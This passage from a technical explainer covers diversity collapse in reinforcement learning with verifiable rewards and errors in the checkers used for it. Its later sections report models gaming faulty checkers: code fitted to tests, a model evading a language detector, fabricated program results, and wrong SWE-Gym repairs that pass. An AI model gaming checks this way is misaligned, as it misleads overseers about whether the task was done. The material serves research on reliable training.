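The method also helped in a search for drug-like molecules, each scored between 0 and 1. With 10,000 evaluations, it found 7,371 different molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, a standard method. On a harder version with 5,000 evaluations, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found one.

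The results depended heavily on the group size and the floor. On the causal task with groups of eight, recovery rose from 27.5% to 42.0% when the floor was raised from 0.1 to 0.2, even though a higher floor weakens the correction. At a floor of 0.2, recovery was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes a trade-off in which larger groups estimate frequencies better but produce more extreme weights. That trade-off doesn't easily explain why recovery fell at 32 and rose again at 64.

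### Starting from the base model's probabilities

GX-Chen and colleagues' MARA also aims for equal probabilities, but it changes the rewards to cancel the base model's preferences. It takes the accepted output that the base model finds most likely as an anchor and gives each accepted output y the reward

1 + β · log( a(anchor) / a(y) )

where a is the base model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. In Dymetman's five-output example, the accepted outputs have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. At β = 0.1, their rewards become 1.079, 1 and 1.020, and the optimum of the penalised objective makes all three equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report more varied outputs from both language models and models that write molecules.

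MARA's bonus, like UCPO's, depends on the probability of the text, so it could favour gibberish that the checker accepts, just as a uniform spread over texts could. At β = 0.001, an accepted text whose log probability is 1,000 below the anchor's would get double the reward.

Kruszewski and colleagues instead aim for the filtered model, g(y), which keeps the base model's proportions. Each output gets the reward

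min( (g(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, M )

minus the average for the other outputs in the group. The cap M is 10. A rejected output has g(y) = 0 and therefore a reward of −1 before this subtraction. The parameter α controls how much an accepted output's reward depends on whether the policy neglects it.

Suppose the filtered model gives A a probability of two thirds and B one third, while the policy gives A 0.625, B 0.125 and failures the remaining 0.25. At α = 0, the reward is 0.07 for A and 1.67 for B. At α = 0.5, it is 0.03 for A and 0.63 for B. At α = 0.999, it is almost exactly 0 for both, so the reward only separates accepted outputs from failures, as in ordinary RLVR. A low α therefore helps keep solutions in use when the policy produces them much less often than the filtered model does, while a high α mainly raises the success rate.

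The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, with 10,000 training problems and 200 test problems. No setting of α gave the best result on both pass@1 and pass@256. At α = 0.25, the trained model had the highest pass@256 of all the methods tested, and its pass@1 was considerably better than before training. At α = 0.995 and above, pass@1 matched ordinary reinforcement learning, and pass@256 was usually better.

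A strong penalty for diverging from the base model (β = 0.1) was also fairly effective. With that penalty, as with α = 0.25, only three problems that the model could solve before training went unsolved in 256 attempts afterward. Ordinary GRPO and α = 0.999 made more problems easy for the model, but also left more previously solvable problems unsolved. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues inspected, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

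The method needs the base model's probability for every output and an estimate of its success rate on each prompt. That estimate comes from outputs already sampled, so no extra generation is needed. Without the cap, training is unstable at α of 0.5 or below, because the ratio of g to π can be very large for a neglected output.

### Updating less on easy prompts

Plyusov and colleagues begin with the risk that a group teaches the policy something but contains no example of a rare solution. For a prompt with success rate p, a rare solution with probability r and a group of N outputs, the chance of this is

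(1 − r)^N − (p − r)^N − (1 − p)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is absent. The other two remove the groups with a single verdict. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.02, the chance rises and then falls:

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update that misses the rare solution | 48% | 81% | 84% | 72% | 52% | 8% |

Very small groups often produce no update, and very large groups usually contain the rare solution. The commonly used group size of eight is close to the worst in this example, although the worst size depends on p and r.

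Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − c/N)^γ

where c is the number of accepted outputs. With γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.94 for one success in eight, 0.71 for four and 0.35 for seven. In large groups, GRPO weights a prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so multiplying by √(1 − p) leaves 1/√p. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 therefore lies between the plain policy gradient, with weight 1, and MaxRL, with weight 1/p.

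F-GRPO's multiplier treats all accepted outputs for a prompt alike. In the group with five copies of A and one of B, it halves every advantage, so the push on A is still five times the push on B. Any protection for B comes from moving the policy less on prompts it already solves, or from changing how prompts affect one another through shared parameters. A maze experiment supports the second explanation. Each maze had exactly one accepted path, so there was no variety to protect, but F-GRPO raised final pass@256 from 67–77% to 76–97% across six group sizes.

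Plyusov and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, penalty for leaving the base model | 37.2% | 72.0% |
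| Differential smoothing, groups of 8 | 37.7% | 73.8% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

(Differential smoothing adjusts rewards using the log probability of each output.)

F-GRPO matched the pass@256 of GRPO with groups of 32 while generating a quarter as many outputs per prompt. However, lowering GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's average update size produced 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained over GRPO. Groups of two had the highest pass@256, and their pass@1 was only about one point lower than that of groups of eight. Much of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from changing the policy less.

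Plyusov and colleagues tested F-GRPO's multiplier across three models and three underlying algorithms. It raised average pass@256 on mathematics by 3.9 points and never lowered average pass@1. In tests by Lochab and colleagues, F-GRPO raised pass@64 on all three models but lowered pass@1 by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The two groups used different training data and settings, and Plyusov and colleagues chose γ separately for each combination of model and algorithm.

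A pass@k objective goes further in the same direction. For k = 8, its weight on a prompt falls from 8 at p near zero to 0.06 at p = 0.5. If k = 4, the group with A and B produces no update, because any four of its eight outputs include at least one success. The objective therefore can't help B on that prompt, and it gives little weight to prompts on which pass@1 could still improve. In the three-model comparison above, it lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points relative to GRPO. It raised pass@64 by about 3 points on two models and 0.2 points on the third. On Lean proofs, Kruszewski and colleagues found that it improved pass@256 but left pass@1 close to the untrained model's.

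Bayesian Boundary Gating, from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, weights each group by how much a small increase in p would raise pass@256. This weight falls much more steeply than F-GRPO's as successes increase. Going from one success in eight to two cuts it by a factor of 37, while F-GRPO's multiplier falls by 7% with γ = 0.5. Groups with no successes get the largest weight, but it has an effect only if the update can learn from failures alone.

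### Rewarding answers that have been rare

Outcome-based exploration adds a bonus for answers that have rarely appeared. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) propose two versions in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, one that counts answers over the whole training run and another that penalises repeated answers within a batch. On mathematics problems, they report better accuracy and less loss of variety. Their methods count final answers, so when a problem has only one correct answer, the bonus encourages the model to try other answers rather than other ways of reaching the correct one.

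d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a similar bonus that applies only to correct outputs. It estimates how common each solution is from earlier successes and from the rest of the group, then adds to the advantage of an output with an uncommon solution. Like UCPO and inverse scaling, the bonus can reinforce B only when B appears in the current group.

### Storing one example of each solution

Re:Max, by d'Aliberti and colleagues, removes the need to find B again. When a solution first appears during training, the method stores one output that reaches it, up to 16 solutions per prompt. Each training step then combines the usual MaxRL update with an update on one prompt's stored examples. The loss for these is

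−(1/|B|) · sum over stored examples e of log π(e|x)/|e|

where |B| is the number of stored examples and |e| is the length of an example in tokens. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes, with equal weight for each solution however often the model finds it.

In the simple model with one score per solution, the loss pushes a stored solution's score in proportion to one divided by the number of stored solutions, minus the solution's current probability. If the two stored solutions, A and B, have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.125, this difference is −0.125 for A and +0.375 for B. As B's probability falls towards zero, the difference rises towards 0.5, whereas B's expected push from sampling falls to zero. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in this model, a stored solution's probability stays above some positive minimum once the set of stored examples is fixed. The proof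 does not cover solutions that training has never found.

The tests used ModeBench, whose checker identifies the solution in each output. The table shows how much replay added to final results on the easiest level, compared with the same training without replay. PCMD is the chance that two accepted outputs reach different solutions.

| Model size | Added to Dr. GRPO: pass@8, PCMD | Added to MaxRL: pass@8, PCMD |
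|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +34 points, +0.29 | +31 points, +0.30 |
| 1 billion | +44 points, +0.27 | +13 points, +0.05 |
| 3 billion | +28 points, +0.13 | +15 points, +0.09 |

More variety does not by itself raise the success rate, so the large gains in pass@8 need a separate explanation. One cause is that replay keeps training on stored successes when a group produces no update because its outputs all pass or all fail. For the smallest model on the Python task, this happened in 98.5% of Dr. GRPO's groups.

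For the smallest model, storing only the first solution to each problem raised average pass@8 from 0.44 to 0.71 and PCMD from 0.004 to 0.22. Storing every solution raised them to 0.80 and 0.37, so the first solution alone accounted for more than half of each gain. Weighting solutions equally, rather than by how often the model found them, added an average of 0.32 distinct solutions per eight outputs, with no clear effect on pass@8.

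Without replay, sampling 50% more outputs in Dr. GRPO, through longer training or larger groups, left PCMD at about 0.01 and did not raise pass@8. Replay added 2.4% to update time and 1.1% to total run time.

d'Aliberti and colleagues report that their replay methods beat eight other training methods on average pass@8 and PCMD across the five tasks. The rivals included UCPO and GAPO, which adjusts rewards according to how often each solution appears in the group. Relative to Dr. GRPO, GAPO raised average PCMD by 0.23 and Re:Max raised it by 0.32. GAPO did better on the pantry task, where its gain was 0.65.

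The setup of the comparison favours replay in two ways. The other methods used their published settings, without tuning for ModeBench. One of them, RLEP, also replays past successes, but its stored examples covered barely more than one solution per prompt for the smallest model. When RLEP could store new successes during training, it raised PCMD by 0.13 and recovered about a third of replay's advantage.

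A penalty for moving away from the base model also beat replay on one task, the pantry task. With β = 0.3, the smallest model reached a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.80 for replay added to Dr. GRPO. The base model already chose very varied ingredients on this task, so staying close to it was enough. On the equation task, pass@8 was only 0.21 with the same penalty, compared with 0.82 with replay.

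There is little evidence from larger models. At 7 billion parameters, with one run per task, Re:Max raised average pass@8 on four tasks from 0.45 to 0.79. Most of the gain came from the equation task, where MaxRL's success rate fell to zero. Replay kept pass@8 at 0.74 on that task, but PCMD was only 0.02, so the model could still solve the problems, with almost no variety in its outputs. On the pantry task, replay made little difference.

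### Several answers in one output

A model can also list several answers in one output and receive a reward for the whole list. Each answer can depend on those already in the list, so the model can avoid repeats, which it can't do when it samples answers independently. In the earlier example where the model's two most likely answers were 12 and 15, a list of both would always include the correct one.

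Training of this kind improves coverage but lowers top-1 accuracy. If the reward depends only on whether the list contains a correct answer, the model gets no extra reward for putting its best answer first. If the reward instead counts correct answers, the model could fill the list with rewordings of one solution unless the checker can detect that they are the same.

### Blending the weights of two checkpoints

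The last remedy requires no new training. It averages the parameters of the final model with those of a checkpoint from earlier in the run:

blended weights = (1 − λ) · early weights + λ · final weights

Dang and colleagues blended early and later checkpoints of models trained by supervised fine-tuning, where pass@1 had risen while pass@k fell. Blending recovered nearly all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments, interpolation with an early checkpoint raised solution coverage by 37%. The developer needs a checkpoint saved before the variety disappeared, and must choose the blending weight λ by testing the blended models.

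### Which methods need to tell solutions apart?

| Method | Must identify solutions? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| UCPO | No | The policy's probability for each output |
| MARA | No | The base model's probability for each output |
| α-divergence training | No | The base model's probabilities and success rate |
| F-GRPO, Bayesian Boundary Gating, pass@k objectives | No | The number of successes in each group |
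| Inverse scaling | Yes | Groups large enough to estimate frequencies |
| Outcome-based exploration | Yes, at least by final answer | Counts of earlier or current answers |
| Re:Max | Yes | Stored examples |
| Several answers in one output | Yes, if the reward counts distinct answers | Longer outputs |
| Checkpoint blending | No | A saved early checkpoint |

The main tests of UCPO, F-GRPO, α-divergence training and Re:Max used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the evidence for Re:Max comes from models with 3 billion or fewer. Re:Max's ModeBench tasks require short answers without written reasoning.

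The need to identify solutions matters most in ordinary mathematics training, where the checker compares only final answers, so all correct outputs carry the same label. Inverse scaling then multiplies all their rewards by the same number, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels, making the method identical to GRPO. Re:Max can store only one derivation per problem. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tested replay with such a checker, adding it to Dr. GRPO still raised pass@32 on all six mathematics benchmarks, for example from 77% to 85% on AMC, another school competition. Adding replay to MaxRL made little difference on the four benchmarks where they tested it.

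Programs may be a middle ground, since running them can reveal differences that a pass/fail result doesn't show. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on eight competition problems and treated programs as the same solution if they gave the same outputs on a fixed set of tests. Replay raised the pass rate of training outputs by 1.4 percentage points, a much smaller effect than on ModeBench.

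## What happens when the checker rejects correct outputs or accepts wrong ones?

All these training methods treat the checker's verdict as correct, but real checkers make two kinds of mistakes. A false rejection (false negative) gives 0 to a correct output, and a false acceptance (false positive) gives 1 to a wrong one. False rejections are a particular risk when many outputs are correct, because nobody can list every correct output in advance.

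### One stored answer, many correct ones

The simplest checker compares an output with one stored answer, so it can reject correct outputs that word the answer differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether quantum physics is deterministic, with "No" as the stored answer. A typical rule-based checker accepts "No" but rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic."

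Mathematics checkers include an equivalence test, which should treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, but these tests vary widely in quality. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one. In another study cited in the survey, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science.

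An equivalence test does not help when several answers are correct. *AutoCode* (2025) explains that if a programming problem asks for any valid path through a graph, the checker has to verify the submitted path itself, because a correct path may differ from the stored one. Programming contests call a checker written for such a problem a special judge. According to *CodeContests+* (2025), about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a popular contest site, have several valid outputs.

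Some researchers leave out problems where correct programs can print different answers. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) removed them from its training data to avoid false rejections, and *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excluded them from its benchmark. Models trained on data filtered this way get less practice on such problems.

A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step against the rules of logic, so it needs no stored proof and accepts any complete proof of the stated theorem, however unusual. Errors can still come from the statement, which may not express what its author meant. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five formal benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

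### Rejected answers in mathematics training

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false rejections on Big-Math. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four outputs per problem, and a widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 outputs that contained a boxed answer. Two larger language models both judged 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake. The percentage is a share of the rejected outputs, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all outputs. The most common causes of false rejection were answers containing ordinary words, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

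False rejections also make GRPO lose the training signal from useful groups. Early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with groups of eight, the checker rejected all eight outputs for 50% of the prompts, while the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. So 15% of the prompts produced no update even though the policy had solved them at least once.

TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, addresses false rejections by rechecking only the outputs that the rule-based checker rejects. This adds 6% overhead to training. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 questions known to cause false rejections. The table gives the models' final accuracy in percent with the rule-based checker alone and with TinyV added.

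| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 → 68.7 | 62.7 → 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 → 43.4 | 48.2 → 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 → 32.4 | 38.0 → 37.0 |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. Across the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the mathematics model. The rule-based checker also scored those three benchmarks, so it may have rejected some of the correct answers that the models had learned to give by training with TinyV. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

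### How accurate are special judges?

Language models can write special judges, but not reliably. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write judges for 700 problems that needed one, and counted a judge as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. The first attempt produced 334 valid judges. After the model reviewed and repaired its own work, there were 426, leaving 39% of the problems without a valid judge.

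*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 1,000 such problems from the CodeContests+ dataset. A language-model agent tested each judge on wrong outputs that looked right and on unusual correct outputs, and repaired any judge that misclassified one. The agent then wrote test inputs to catch wrong programs that still passed.

| Stage | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
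|---|---|---|
| Original judges and tests | 4.7% | 17.8% |
| Invalid test inputs removed | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Judges repaired | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| Targeted tests added | 3.6% | 4.0% |

Repairing the judges removed a quarter of the remaining false rejections. Most of the false acceptances instead occurred because the test inputs did not reach the case where the program failed. These rates come from contestants' programs, and a policy in training may make different mistakes.

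### Random errors and the threshold for learning

Rad and colleagues model a checker that errs at random. It accepts a correct output with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, whatever else the output contains. If the true success rate is p, the observed success rate is

q = a·p + b·(1 − p) = b + J·p, where J = a − b

Training follows the gradient of q, which is J times the gradient of p. If J is positive, training raises the true success rate. If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse. In the CodeHacker table, J rises from 0.78 in the first row to 0.92 in the last.

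Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
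| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The results change sharply near J = 0, as the model predicts. Rad and colleagues also argue that when J is positive, checker errors slow training but don't change the result it eventually reaches. Their runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to test this. Gupta and Joshi mention an exception, in which a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was 0.4.

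The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, √(q(1 − q)). Suppose a prompt has p = 0.01, the checker has J = 0.5, and groups are very large. If all the errors are false rejections, q is 0.005 and the update is 1.4 times smaller than with a perfect checker. If they are all false acceptances, q is 0.505 and the update is ten times smaller. With groups of eight, the updates are 2.0 and 2.8 times smaller, respectively. On a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time, false rejections reduce the update more than false acceptances do. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long at J = 0.5, but their estimate leaves out this effect.

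### A checker that recognises two of ten solutions

In that experiment, every correct solution was equally likely to have its verdict flipped. A checker that compares outputs with stored answers rejects the same correct solutions every time, which affects the variety of outputs differently.

Suppose a prompt has ten correct solutions, each with probability 0.05, so p = 0.5, and the checker accepts only two of them. The observed success rate is 0.1, and 43% of groups of eight contain no accepted output, compared with 0.4% under a perfect checker. A checker that accepted each correct output with probability 0.2 would produce the same figures. But if each solution has its own score, as in the 1,000-output example, the two checkers produce very different exact gradients.

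| | Recognises two of ten | Accepts any correct output 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate at the start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient for each of the two solutions | +0.045 | +0.005 |
| Gradient for each of the other eight | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Solutions left when every output is correct | 2 | 10 |
| Observed success rate at that point | 1 | 0.2 |

(The last two rows leave out sampling drift, which can reduce either number of solutions further.)

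Because the checker rejects eight correct solutions, training teaches the policy to stop producing them. The true success rate still climbs to 1, though slowly at first, and the false rejections disappear because the policy no longer writes correct solutions that the checker would reject. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the eight solutions were lost.

The true success rate, p, can also fall at first if the checker rejects the policy's most probable correct solution. Suppose that solution has probability 0.45, a correct solution that the checker accepts has probability 0.05, and very many wrong outputs share the rest. One gradient step of size 1 then lowers p from 0.500 to 0.496, because the rejected solution loses more probability than the accepted one gains.

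In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of adaptation when they trained models on decimal sums with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rejected correct answers that used a common formula marker. The models stopped using the marker and reached almost the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but took longer. Another checker rejected any output that a language detector classified as English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to evade the detector by adding repetitive English words.

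The policy can adapt only if it sometimes produces a form that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing there.

### Outputs that pass without doing the task

Both functions quoted earlier for the divisor task pass its four tests. But for n = 25, the function that tests divisibility returns 3 and the one that looks only at the size of n returns 2, and neither number divides 25. Wrong outputs that pass the tests belong to the accepted set and count as much in the objective as correct solutions.

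Training may then favour the fitted code simply because it is easier to sample. Suppose the base model writes a general solution 1% of the time and code fitted to the tests 5% of the time. The filtered model writes the fitted code 83% of the time and the general solution 17%. Ordinary gradient steps widen that gap. If each of the two has its own score and the rejected outputs are numerous and individually rare, the model writes the general solution only 0.13% of the time by the point where the observed success rate reaches 90%. The reward has then risen fifteenfold, while the true success rate has fallen by almost nine tenths. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes this combination as the signature of reward hacking.

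J does not indicate the problem here. It starts at 0.95, because the checker accepts every correct output and only 5% of the wrong ones, and it is still positive at the end. The threshold rule assumes that the checker's errors are unrelated to the output's content, but here the policy can learn to produce the outputs that trigger those errors.

Egashira and colleagues found that the damage from false acceptances depends on what the policy has to do to trigger them. One of their checkers accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and another did the same for "python". The OLMo model could open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, so its accuracy only stalled, at 64.3% by Gupta and Joshi's account, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. With "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

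A third checker accepted answers within a fixed relative distance of the right one. At a tolerance of 10%, a sum whose answer is 79.637 has about 16,000 other acceptable answers with three decimals. Within about 50 steps, the checker accepted nearly all wrong answers, so rewards hardly varied and learning stopped. Another version halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final accuracy was worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

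Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside such designed tests. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts studies that find RLVR robust to false acceptances, and trace any cheating to the base model, with studies that find RLVR amplifies false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi's survey contains examples of both. On logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, one trained model instead listed the label of each example on up to 74% of the hard tasks. But in a study of programming problems with weak tests, the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

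### Software repairs in SWE-Gym

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. Each task gives the agent a real software project and a description of a fault, and hidden tests decide whether its repair passes. The researchers had two language models look for these errors and counted one only if running code confirmed it.

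Of 1,854 different repairs that passed the tests on a cleaned set of tasks, at least 26.1% were wrong. Another 37.3% could not be classified as right or wrong, so the true share may be higher. In one task from pandas, a Python data library, the accepted repair ignored one of the function's options, and no test used that option.

These wrong repairs stayed about equally common throughout training. Zhang and colleagues wrote new tests for 143 tasks, and the tests caught a quarter of the false acceptances in a sample. In runs trained without the new tests, about 19% of passing repairs on these tasks would have failed them throughout training. In the two runs that allowed the comparison, policies trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than policies trained without them. A likely reason is that these mistakes differ from task to task, so the policy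 has no single trick to learn, unlike with "python".

False rejections were even more common. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks that the models judged, a test rejected a correct repair, often because the test required something the task description didn't mention. One task asked for a warning that a feature would be withdrawn, but the hidden test required the project's exact wording. All eight outputs in one group added a warning. The two that matched the wording passed, and four others failed only that test. GRPO therefore rewarded the policy for guessing the project's wording, much as in the example of the checker that recognises two of ten solutions.

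A prompt can also go unsolved because its test rejects correct outputs. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the base model never solved had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A training method that draws extra samples for unsolved prompts would draw many of them for tasks with faulty tests.

Discarding the tasks the model never solves is not enough, however, because the faulty tasks it sometimes solves are the ones that produce updates. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones raised the score by 1.1 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 2.1 points on the other. The individual runs overlap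 on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original ones.
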